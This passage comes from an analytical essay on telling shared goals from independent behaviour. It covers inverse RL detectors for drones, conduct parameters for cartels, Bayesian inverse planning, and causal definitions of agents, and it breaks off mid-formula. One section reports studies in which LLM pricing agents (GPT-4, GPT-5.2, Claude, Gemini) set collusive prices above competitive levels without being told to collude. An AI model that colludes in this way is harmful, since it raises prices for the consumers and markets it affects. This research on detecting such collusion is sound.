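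Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, simulated three drones and ten radar signals 300 times. When the drones coordinated, the calculated probability stayed at 1 at every noise level tested. When each drone responded at random, the probability rose with the noise, making false declarations of coordination more likely. The paper reports these probabilities but not error rates at a particular threshold. Because coordinated drones always scored 1, Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 when there is little noise, to avoid false declarations. But with γ = 0.99, the theorem allows the detector to miss real coordination up to 99% of the time, so the observer would be relying on the simulations as evidence that it rarely does.

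The simulated drones also don't fit the theory well. The theorem assumes that utilities are concave and that every drone gets part of the budget. But one of the simulated utilities quadruples when the drone's manoeuvres double, another nearly triples, and the third doubles. The sum of these utilities is highest when a single drone gets the whole budget.

The same paper proposes a robust method for estimating utilities from noisy data. The method chooses the values of φ and w that need the least slack, on average, under the worst noise distribution within a set distance of the data. The researchers measured error as the largest gap between the efficient choices under the true and estimated utilities. Over 100 simulations, the robust method's average error was about 5.1, compared with 6.0 for the standard method. Its worst-case error was about 5.7, compared with 6.5. Neither method's errors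 changed much when the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3.

### Independent agents with separate budgets

The random drones were easy to rule out. A more realistic alternative is drones that each pursue their own objective without coordinating. Snow and Krishnamurthy write that the detector can tell coordinated drones from independent ones, but the detector's inequalities don't support this claim.

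Each inequality contains only one agent's choices, and no term links the agents. Each agent's inequalities are Afriat's inequalities for a buyer with its own budget. The 2023 radar paper by Snow and Krishnamurthy describes a radar that maximises its own utility in isolation, subject to its own limit, αₖ·β ≤ 1. A network of such radars would pass the test for coordination.

Choosing different inequalities would not help, because efficient groups and independent agents produce the same data when goods are private, that is, when each agent cares only about its own share. If a group is efficient, each agent's share must be the best one available at its cost, because otherwise that agent could exchange it for a better one without making the others worse off. Each agent therefore behaves like a separate buyer with a budget equal to the cost of its share.

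For the converse, suppose that each agent p maximises a concave utility Uᵖ within its own budget. For any other share β,

Uᵖ(β) ≤ Uᵖ(βₖᵖ) + wₖᵖ αₖ·(β − βₖᵖ).

Dividing by wₖᵖ and summing over the agents shows that the sum of utilities weighted by 1/wₖᵖ can rise only if total spending rises. The agents' choices are therefore efficient for the group, although none of them considered the others. A general form of this result is the first welfare theorem in economics, under which independent traders who face the same prices reach an efficient outcome.

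The same equivalence holds when the observer sees only totals. If the totals can be divided so that every member's share satisfies GARP, the group could be an efficient household or a set of strangers whose purchases the observer has added together. In Browning and Chiappori's surveys, the evidence that couples decide together comes partly from knowing that they live together.

Because of the equivalence, the detector would also declare coordination for at least 95% of groups of independent maximisers when γ = 0.05. The proof that it rarely misses coordination relies only on the true responses satisfying the inequalities, and the true responses of independent maximisers satisfy them too.

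The detector can't distinguish efficient coordination from Nash play in a potential game either. Krishnamurthy's test for such play, described earlier, sums the same terms over the agents. If the inequalities hold for each agent, so does their sum. So when the observer sees every agent's share, any data that pass the coordination test also pass the Nash test.

An observer could gain some evidence by assuming that the agents' influence never changes. The two papers on drones and the 2023 paper on radars all state the theorem for fixed weights, though the 2022 paper and Krishnamurthy's monograph present the test differently. The inequalities don't require the weights to be fixed. In the bread and cheese example, A's bread and B's cheese satisfy them, although the couple's total purchases rule out any fixed weights. To impose fixed weights, the observer would have to require wₖᵖ to be the same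 for all agents in each observation, after rescaling their utilities. An extra unit of budget would then always have to be worth the same to every agent. Many independent agents would fail this stricter test, but two people with logarithmic utilities and constant separate budgets would pass.

The cost of agents' choices can also show whether they share a budget. An observer can compute this cost for each radar as αₖ·βₖᵖ. If each radar has its own fixed limit, its cost stays the same whatever the target does. If the individual costs change between observations while their total stays fixed, the radars are probably drawing on a common supply of power. Constant individual costs would not rule out coordination, though, since a coordinated network might always divide its power in the same way.

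### Shared goods

The argument about separate budgets depends on each agent caring only about its own share. If agents pool what they buy, the detector can also miss a group with a common goal. Suppose A and B want as many cheese sandwiches as possible for a shared picnic, and each sandwich takes one unit of bread and one of cheese. They have 15 to spend in each of the two weeks and divide the shopping as follows.

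| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | A buys | B buys | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 1 cheese | 1 bread, 4 cheese | 5 bread, 5 cheese |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bread, 4 cheese | 4 bread, 1 cheese | 5 bread, 5 cheese |

Five sandwiches are the most A and B can make, so they achieve their common goal perfectly. But A's purchases are the ones that violated GARP in the first example, so the detector would classify A and B as not coordinating. The Nash test gives a different answer, because A's gains from switching bundles cancel out B's losses when the inequalities are added together. The observer could avoid the detector's mistake by testing A and B's combined purchases, but would need to know that they pool their shopping.

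Shared goods can also let an observer distinguish efficient partners from independent ones. Suppose A and B each eat their own food but share the warmth of a fire. They have the same concave utility function, and each buys half the firewood.

| | Price of food | Price of firewood | Food for each | Shared firewood | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
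| Year 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 8.50 |

An efficient couple could have made these choices. The second year's plan would have cost 9.50 in the first year, more than they spent that year, so they may prefer the second plan but have been unable to afford it.

Partners who decide separately could not have made these choices. In the first year, either partner could have saved 0.50 by buying one more unit of food and one fewer of firewood. Neither did, so each must prefer 1 unit of food and 4 of firewood to 2 of food and 3 of firewood. Since utility is concave, each must also prefer the first year's combination to the second year's 4 units of food and 1 of firewood. But in the second year, either partner acting alone could have returned to the first year's combination and saved 1.50 by buying 3 more units of firewood and 3 fewer of food. Neither did, so each must also prefer the second year's combination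 to the first year's, which is a contradiction.

The two cases differ because a partner who decides alone pays the full price of firewood that also warms the other, whereas an efficient couple counts the benefit to both. An observer can't always see this difference in the data. Suppose that each partner's utility is log(food) + log(firewood), and that the couple maximise the sum. At every price, they buy the same amounts as two partners who decide separately, have equal budgets and each have utility log(food) + 2 log(firewood). To tell the two couples apart, an observer would need to know how much each partner values a fire when living alone.

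In the radar and drone models, unlike in the firewood example, each machine's utility depends only on its own choices. If one drone's manoeuvres helped another, for example by drawing the radar away from it, an efficient group would manoeuvre more than drones that each maximised only their own utility. To test for efficiency, the observer would then have to specify which drones can help one another and how, instead of treating them as buyers who share only a budget.

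## Telling joint profit maximisation from competition

Firms that sell the same product affect one another, because each extra unit that one firm sells lowers the price the others can get. Economists call a firm's way of dealing with this its conduct, and they ask whether observed prices come from firms maximising their joint profit or each maximising its own. They can reasonably assume that firms want profit, and they can learn from sales data how buyers respond to prices. But firms rarely reveal their costs, and without cost data a cartel can look like competitors with high costs, as in the earlier Cournot example.

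### One equation for cartels and competitors

Let P(Q) be the price at which buyers take a total quantity Q, let P′(Q) be its slope, and let MC be the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Economists describe many kinds of conduct with one equation:

P + θQP′(Q) = MC.

Selling one more unit brings in the price P but lowers the price of all the others, which costs the industry −QP′(Q) in revenue. The conduct parameter θ is the fraction of this loss that a firm takes into account when choosing its output. It is 1 for a cartel, 1/n for each of n identical Cournot firms, which count only the loss on their own units, and 0 under perfect competition, where firms ignore their effect on the price. An observer who knew both demand and marginal cost could calculate θ from a single price.

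Even then, θ would not measure firms' goals, because firms with different goals can have the same θ. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2024) discusses two models that could produce it. In one, each firm maximises its own profit plus κ times its rivals' profits, which gives θ = [1 + (n − 1)κ]/n for n identical firms. In the other, each firm maximises only its own profit but expects its rivals to add v units to their output for every unit it adds, which gives θ = (1 + v)/n. With two firms, θ is 1 if each values the other's profit as much as its own, and also if each maximises only its own profit but expects the other to match any increase in output.

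### Why demand has to change in two ways

Suppose demand is P = a − Q. A cartel with a marginal cost of 4 sets P − Q = 4. Two Cournot firms, each producing q = Q/2 units at a marginal cost of 4 + q, set P − q = 4 + q. Both conditions simplify to P = 4 + Q, so the two industries respond identically to any change in a.

| Demand | Cartel, marginal cost 4 | Duopoly, marginal cost 4 + q |
| --- | --- | --- |
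| P = 16 − Q | Sells 6 at a price of 10 | Sells 6 at a price of 10 |
| P = 20 − Q | Sells 8 at a price of 12 | Sells 8 at a price of 12 |
| P = 16 − 2Q | Sells 3 at a price of 10 | Sells 3.43 at a price of 9.14 |

Every θ from 0 to 1 fits the first two rows if the industry's marginal cost is 4 + (1 − θ)Q, and observing more values of a would not narrow that range. A change in the slope of demand would, because it changes how much revenue a firm loses by selling more, and a cartel gives that loss more weight than a competitor does. With demand P = 16 − 2Q, the industry sells 12/(3 + θ), so we can calculate θ from the quantity sold.

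However, a change in slope alone can't distinguish joint profit maximisation from competition. A competing duopoly with a constant marginal cost of 7 would also sell 6 at a price of 10 in the first row and 3 at a price of 10 in the last. Only the middle row rules out this duopoly, which would sell 8.67 there. The observer therefore needs changes in both the intercept and the slope of demand.

Timothy Bresnahan made this argument in 1982 for linear demand and costs. He called for a demand rotation, a change that tilts the demand curve. In the same year, Lawrence Lau gave what economists took to be the general condition. He claimed that θ is unidentifiable, apart from one special case, exactly when all the outside influences on demand act through a single index. Matsumura and Otani show that this is wrong. By their theorem, θ and the cost function are unidentifiable exactly when demand has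 the form

P = Q^α r(X) + s(Q),

where X stands for the outside influences, such as buyers' incomes. (They exclude α = −1/θ, for which changes in X leave the firms' output unchanged.) If α = 0, X moves only the intercept, and if α = 1, it changes only the slope. A single influence that changes both is enough to identify θ, as long as something unrelated to demand also moves the firms' costs.

A simulation shows that a larger sample helps little when demand doesn't vary in the right way. Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, re-examined a claim that economists can't estimate θ even in Bresnahan's linear model. The simulations behind that claim varied the slope of demand but not its intercept. With a true θ of 0.5 and almost no noise, the estimates averaged −0.24 for samples of 50 markets and −0.18 for samples of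 1,000, and they were just as scattered in the larger samples. When the intercept also varied, the typical error fell from 0.35 with 50 markets to 0.06 with 1,000, even though these data were much noisier.

### Selfish firms at the cartel price

So far, firms have met only once. Now suppose that two firms with a marginal cost of 4 sell an identical product every month, demand is P = 16 − Q, and buyers choose whichever firm is cheaper. In a single month, each firm would undercut the other until the price fell to 4. But each could adopt the rule of charging the cartel price of 10 as long as the other has always done so, and charging 4 forever after any undercutting. Following the rule earns each firm 18 a month, or a discounted total of 18/(1 − γ). Undercutting slightly earns almost 36 once and nothing afterwards. If γ is at least ½, neither firm gains by undercutting, so the cartel price can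 be sustained in a Nash equilibrium even though each firm cares only about its own profits and they have signed no contract.

Now suppose that demand each month follows one of the three curves in the table, with equal probability, and that the firms see which one before they set their prices. The temptation to undercut is greatest when demand is P = 20 − Q, because the cartel profit is then 64, compared with 36 and 18 under the other two curves. If γ is at least 0.62, the firms can still charge the cartel price every month. If they do, an observer would correctly infer a marginal cost of 4 and θ = 1, but could not tell these two selfish firms from a single owner, even with the demand rotation.

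If γ is slightly lower, at 0.612, the firms can't sustain a price of 12 in the best months and have to charge 10, so the price is 10 under all three demand curves. An observer who assumes that marginal cost is a linear function of output would find that only θ = 0 fits, with a marginal cost of 10. This looks like perfect competition, but the firms are earning 97% of the cartel's profit.

Kenneth Corts raised this kind of objection in 1999. As Matsumura and Otani summarise it, the estimate of θ can be wrong when firms' behaviour lies outside the model, as it does in repeated games. In the example, the estimate depends on how prices respond to demand, whereas market power depends on how far prices exceed cost. One reply is to assume that firms compete afresh in each period, but this makes θ meaningful again only by ruling out the repeated play that lets selfish firms collude.

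Much recent work compares specific models of conduct instead of estimating θ. It uses instruments, which are outside variables that shift firms' incentives differently under different models. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) recommends asking which of two models fits better. A test of whether one model is exactly right will reject even the true form of conduct if the data are precise and the researcher has made a small mistake about demand or costs. In the paper's application, such a test rejected every model. The paper also provides a check for instruments too weak to separate the models. Two of the four sets of instruments in the application failed it.

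*An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) offers a simpler test that doesn't require estimates of demand and costs. It compares how well two regressions explain prices. A firm in a cartel should set prices as if it owned its partners' products. The test is useful to a regulator, who may care only whether prices are collusive. But selfish firms that sustain the cartel price also price as if they owned each other's products, so a better fit for the collusive model wouldn't show that the firms had a common goal.

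### Forcing a price cut

When software sets prices, researchers can choose its goal themselves and then interfere with its behaviour, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues did in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used two Q-learning programs, which estimated the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Each program set one firm's price and was rewarded only with that firm's profit. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge well above the one-period Nash price.

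The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price, and both returned to high prices over the next several periods. Because demand hadn't changed, a controller maximising joint profit would have gone straight back to the earlier prices, and so would two programs that shared that goal. The price war is therefore evidence of separate goals, which could not have been inferred from the high prices alone.

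High prices don't always depend on such punishments. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies in which learning programs reached apparently collusive prices because they had tried too few alternatives, or because of how their learning rule worked. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the increase came from how the programs interacted, though it doesn't show whether they had learned to punish price cuts.

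### Language models as pricing agents

Language models don't need the long training in their target market that limits the practical use of Q-learning programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. In this market, the one-period Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92.

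Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and the second pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second prompt and were even higher under the first, with profits close to a monopolist's. When they repeated the experiment with the first prompt in February 2026, using GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, prices averaged 1.79.

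They also looked for signs of punishment. Under the first prompt, an agent's price tended to be about 0.01 lower if its competitor's last price had been 0.10 lower, and about 0.05 lower if its own last price had been. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. It is a weak one, however. If one firm cut its price permanently, these figures imply that the other would eventually follow by only a fifth as much. Two patient firms that expected this response would settle at a price of about 1.56, well below what the agents charged. (The figures come from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.)

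The agents may have kept prices high because they expected more retaliation than they would have met. To test whether this expectation mattered, the researchers went back to early points in the completed runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price was 0.039 higher on average, while a sentence about undercutting made it 0.038 lower. These effects are small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92, but they show that the agents' written expectations influenced their prices. An observer who tried to explain the high prices by the agents' rewards alone might wrongly infer that each cared about the other's profit.

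Changing the agents' patience or the number of firms could help to show whether high prices come from a shared objective or from selfish firms colluding. If demand stays the same, a controller maximising joint profit sets the monopoly price however little it values the future. Selfish firms can sustain that price only if they are patient enough, and they need more patience as their number grows. With identical products, the minimum discount factor γ is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient language-model agents kept prices high, while agents instructed to value only the present priced competitively. Among patient agents, price elevation was 36% with three firms, 11% with four and 3% with five. Both results fit selfish agents better than agents with a shared goal, although larger groups also find it harder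 to coordinate when they share a goal.

How researchers describe patience to the agents also matters. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but gave no discount factor. Prices stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than before. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gave its agents explicit discount factors, and prices rose steadily as the discount factor increased.

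Competing firms are unlikely to all use the same model, so Lee took the cheapest model from each of four companies and put these models in markets with four firms. Reasoning was turned off or set to its minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations of the models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each, and measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly profit.

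| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The GPT firms usually set prices so high that buyers left the market, so their low profits don't mean that they were competing hard.

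The mixture of Gemini and Claude came closest to a cartel's profit, but its agents did little to punish undercutting. Across all their markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. A firm that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 until the others reacted. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they had stopped looking for more profitable ones, so their behaviour fits neither a cartel's deliberate policy nor the threats that sustain high prices in a repeated game.

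In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, all four firms kept their opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm earned less than half of the Nash profit. Any one of them could have earned about 14 times as much in the next period by cutting its price to 2.00, and all four would have gained by cutting together. An observer who knew the demand but not the marginal cost, which was 1, could still explain the price of 3.00 as the choice of a cartel with a marginal cost of 2.73 or of four competitors with a marginal cost of 2.75.

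## Estimating who shares a goal with whom

Economists who test firms' conduct compare a few models of a whole market, such as a cartel and a set of competitors. Cognitive scientists have built similar tests for small groups, partly to explain how people can tell after a few moves whether strangers are working together. To infer who is on which team, their models list the possible teams, predict how the members of each would act, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as the agents move. This is called inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to the plans that could have produced them.

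### Updating on an act of help

Suppose A can give up 2 units so that B gains 5. A is either selfish or wants the highest total for the two of them. With logistic choice at temperature 1 (λ = 1), A helps with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is what helping is worth to A.

| A's reward | Value of helping | Probability of helping | Probability of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own units only | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
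| Total for A and B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by how many times more likely A's action is under one than under the other. One act of help multiplies the odds that A serves the total by 8, and three independent acts multiply them by about 510. An observer who started 1% confident that A serves the total would then be 84% confident. A refusal is stronger evidence than an act of help, because it multiplies the odds that A is selfish by about 19.

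These figures depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, three acts multiply the odds by only 28. The acts must also be independent. If A repeats its first choice out of habit, the second and third acts add no evidence.

### Cooperative and competitive planning

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of inference to games in which no single move amounts to cooperating. Two players moved around a small grid. Each attempted move lost the player 1 point, and the round ended when anyone reached a square of their own colour, which was worth 10 points. For both to score, they had to arrive on the same turn.

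Their model gives each player two ways to plan. In the cooperative mode, a player imagines a "group-agent" that controls both players and maximises wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the players' own rewards and w is the weight on the first player. The group-agent's noisy policy π_G gives a probability for each joint action, and player 1 takes its own part by adding up these probabilities over player 2's actions:

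π₁(a₁|s) = Σ π_G(a₁,a₂|s), summed over a₂.

In the competitive mode, each player maximises its own points. In the version used for the experiments, each player also expects the other player to head for its own goal as if it were alone.

After each round, the model compares how probable a player's moves were under the two modes and updates w. If player 1 took the longer route to let player 2 pass, the model predicts that player 1 will do so again.

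About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model used a pair's earlier rounds to predict whether both would score in the next one. Across pairs, the predicted and actual rates of joint success correlated at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. Versions with only one mode had correlations of 0.60 to 0.91 in the two coordination games, but no more than 0.45 in the two social dilemmas, where each player could gain by competing. Some of the full model's success probably comes from using each pair's record, since pairs that have scored together tend to keep doing so.

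Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that the group-agent need not exist, as long as both players imagine the same one. A player may choose between the modes by a rule such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last choice. A selfish player could follow that rule for their own benefit, so an observer who infers that someone is in the cooperative mode learns how they plan but not what they ultimately want.

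### Teams within a larger group

Three agents can divide into teams in five ways: all together, any of three pairs against the third agent, or each alone. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, represent these possibilities with "composable team hierarchies", which they build from three operations:

- Best response plans for one agent's own reward and treats everyone else as part of the environment.
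- Joint planning finds the plan that a single agent would choose if it controlled the whole team and wanted the highest total reward for its members.
- Replacement assumes a policy for some of the agents, which leaves a smaller game for the others.

To model A and B as a team against C, for example, an observer can assume a simple policy for C, replace C with it, and plan jointly for A and B. C can then plan a best response to that team. Each hierarchy H gives a value Q_H to every action, and the observer updates its probability by

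P(H|actions) ∝ P(H) × Πₜ P(aₜ|sₜ,H), with P(a|s,H) ∝ exp[βQ_H(s,a)].

Here β is the inverse temperature. Shum and colleagues showed 37 people nine scenes in which three hunters chased prey on a grid. A lone hunter could catch a hare for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who split 20 points. At three moments in each scene, people rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's when the model averaged over all the hierarchies, and 0.86 when it used only the most likely one. In one scene, a hunter who seemed to be following another towards a stag turned back for a hare, and this single reversal changed both the people's judgement and the model's.

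People also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model without joint planning, in which each hunter responds to simpler versions of the others.

The stag scenes don't distinguish a shared goal from a shared plan. Two hunters who catch a stag get 10 points each, so even a selfish hunter would go for the stag if he expected the other to join him. Because teammates in these scenes had to converge on the same place, a simple rule based on who moves towards whom might also do nearly as well as the model. Shum and colleagues suggest future tests with doors and blocked paths, where such a rule would fail.

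### Who is doing which task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, take the team as given and infer how its members have divided the work. Their agents share a reward and prepare meals in a simulated kitchen. Their algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, considers every way of assigning the agents to sub-tasks such as chopping a tomato. With two agents and two sub-tasks there are four assignments, including two in which both agents work on the same sub-task. The prior rules out sub-tasks that can't start yet and favours quick ones. The algorithm then updates the probability of each assignment based on how well each agent's moves advance its assigned sub-task.

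Each agent acts on the assignment of sub-tasks it calculates to be most probable. If that assignment gives it a sub-task of its own, it plans around the others' expected movements. If two agents share a sub-task, each plans as if a central planner controlled both, then carries out its own part of the plan.

Wu and colleagues asked 60 people to watch six scenes and make 51 judgements each about which agent was doing what. Bayesian Delegation, with one parameter, β, tuned to the human data, matched their average judgements better than four alternatives did.

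In the simulations, some agents with a shared goal coordinated badly, like the skippers in the earlier example who missed each other. Pairs using Bayesian Delegation finished in about 35 steps on average, while two kinds of agent that couldn't represent a shared sub-task took just over 71. The latter did especially badly in a kitchen where a counter separated them and they had to pass each other ingredients.

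Two agents can coordinate better even when only one adapts to the other. A Greedy agent ignores what its partner is doing. Paired with an agent that used Bayesian Delegation, it needed about 59 steps, 12 fewer than two Greedy agents.

### Models from 2026

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, model a pair of people as one "we-agent" and infer how intimate their relationship is. The we-agent weighs what the pair want against physical effort and social discomfort, where

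discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Risk measures how much an action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ (not a discount factor here) sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If two people bite from the same burrito, they are probably close. Sharing it this way is weaker evidence of closeness if they were very hungry or had no knife, because either fact would also explain the choice.

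In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average changes in belief. Models that left out either the discomfort or the other two considerations could not reproduce the full pattern. But every version treated the pair as a single planner, so the fit doesn't show whether observers think of a couple as one agent or as two people who each weigh hunger, effort and embarrassment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single planner leaves out how two people reach a shared understanding, and that it may be unsuitable when one acts reluctantly. They also distinguish intimacy from concern for another's welfare, since co-workers may care a great deal about each other's success and still keep a formal relationship.

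Other recent work estimates facts about individual partners. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) assumes a team and describes an agent that infers which skill an unfamiliar teammate is currently using. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent playing a game of cooperation and defection keeps many candidate descriptions of its partner as a separate individual and reweights them as the game goes on.

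### An altruist who looks like a team member

The factor of 510 in the helping example favours one reward over another, but not a group goal over an individual one. Suppose A belongs to no team but has the total as its own reward. This altruist also helps with probability 0.953, so the likelihood ratio between it and a team member is 1, and no number of helpful acts will change the odds between them. A selfish agent that expects favours worth 5 in return helps with the same probability, since helping is again worth 3 to it.

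Varying the costs and benefits would show how much weight A gives to B's gains, as in estimates of altruism in populations. But an observer needs another kind of evidence to distinguish a team member from an altruist who gives B's gains the same weight.

One possibility is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. Suppose A and B have each helped the other three times. If they are unrelated individuals, each equally likely to be selfish or to serve the total, the chance that both serve the total is one in four. If they are a team, the observer expects both to do so. The six acts therefore multiply the odds that they are a team by about 4. More acts can't raise this factor, but each additional member who helps as reliably doubles it.

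This is evidence that the agents' rewards have a common source, which could be a team or a shared upbringing. If the observer already expects people from the same background to have similar motives, the factor shrinks towards 1. A preference for simpler explanations also doesn't establish whether the agents plan together. Human observers may start with a prior that favours teams. In one of the stag scenes, people recognised a team sooner than the model did, and Shum and colleagues could reduce the difference by giving cooperation a higher prior probability.

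### Changing partners

Suppose B leaves the team and D takes B's place. A then helps D but refuses to help B, at the same costs and benefits as before. If A is loyal to the team, the probability of these two choices is 0.953 × 0.881, or about 0.84. If A is B's friend and indifferent to D, it is 0.119 × 0.047, or about 0.006. The choices are therefore about 150 times as probable if A is loyal to the team as they are if A is B's friend. They are also evidence against A being a general altruist, who would probably have helped both.

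Agents' choices to help whoever is currently on their team don't show that the goal belongs to the team. An individual whose own reward is the total for the current members would make the same choices with the same probabilities. So would a selfish agent who expects only current teammates to return favours. The observer could rule out the selfish agent by making the help anonymous or making it clear that the partners won't meet again. Changing partners can therefore provide evidence that teammates share a goal, but not evidence of whether they plan together or whether the goal is more than a reward each of them has.

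### Acting before the partner does

*Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello et al., 2005) describes human collaboration as involving both shared goals and coordinated plans. An agent that chooses its part in a plan before its partner has moved may be planning jointly. In the earlier Stag Hunt, hare always yields 3, and stag yields 4 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability a hunter assigns to his partner hunting stag. The expected gain from choosing stag over hare is 4q − 3 for a selfish hunter and 8q − 3 for one whose reward is the total payoff. A joint planner, as described by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, instead compares whole plans by their total payoff and does its part in the plan it selects. At a temperature of 1, these three kinds of hunter choose stag with the following probabilities.

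| Expected chance that the partner hunts stag | Selfish hunter | Individual who wants the total | Joint planner for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 12% | 27% | 88% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| 75% | 50% | 95% | 88% |

A single row is not enough to identify the joint planner, because an altruist who gives his partner a 62% chance of hunting stag also hunts stag 88% of the time. But if the observer can change what a hunter expects without changing the payoffs, the altruist's choices will change and the joint planner's won't. This breaks the tie between two agents with the same reward. (A sensible team member would also abandon the plan on learning that the partner was unreliable, so a hunter who responds to expectations could still belong to a team.)

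The two agents differ in how they plan, not in what they want. Two selfish hunters could also agree to hunt stag, since each would get 4 instead of 3, and each could then set out before seeing the other move. An early commitment is therefore evidence only of a shared plan. Blomberg argues in *Intentional cooperation* that people can act as if they were parts of a single agent without cooperating, and that to cooperate they must act as if to bring about the goal of a properly functioning body of which they would be parts.

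An observer could combine this test with one of whether a hunter helps his partner at his own expense. If he commits early whatever he expects of his partner, and also gives up 2 units so that the partner gains 5 with no prospect of a return, he is probably planning jointly for their total reward. But he could still be an individual who values that total and plans as a member of a team. Distinguishing this from his being part of a group with its own goal would require experiments on the members themselves, if any evidence can do it.

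## Experiments on components, and groups of language-model agents

Observation only shows what a group's members do in the situations that happen to arise. If two fishing boats, A and B, always limit their catch in the same seasons, A may be responding to B, B may be responding to A, or both may be responding to the weather. An experimenter can make B overfish and see whether A changes its catch.

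Experiments can also show whether a system acts as it does because of the results its actions produce. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

### Which parts adapt

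The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but 25% of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese and can learn about the change will switch to choosing left.

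A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The system must have a chance to adapt. By this definition, a trained program whose policy no longer changes is usually not an agent, but the program together with its training process is. Likewise, boats that follow fixed rules would not adapt to a new lake, but a company that rewrote the rules would, and the goal may then lie with the company rather than the boats.

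An experimenter could apply the test to one boat by changing how its fishing affects the catch, telling the skipper, and seeing whether he fishes differently. The experimenter could apply it to the fleet by treating the joint action as a single decision. Two selfish skippers would pass both individually and as a fleet. If overfishing stopped bringing in an extra tonne, each skipper would lose his reason to overfish, so the fleet's joint action would change. The fleet adapts to the effects of its actions, although neither skipper has a goal for the fleet.

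Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm that groups separate decisions into agents. It links each decision to the outcomes that the decision-maker values for their own sake, and assigns all linked decisions to the same agent. If two skippers both respond to the total catch, the algorithm treats them as one agent, whether they plan together or decide separately. It also finds one agent if A cares about both catches and B only about his own, because both respond to B's catch.

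The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that linked decisions belong to one agent and unlinked decisions to different ones. Kenton and colleagues explain that no experiment could show whether unrelated decisions come from one agent or two. Under this assumption, a manager who runs boats on two unconnected lakes would count as two agents. The algorithm can identify which outcomes each decision responds to, but its assumptions determine whether the skippers count as a team or as one agent.

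### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For a single decision with k possible actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k)],

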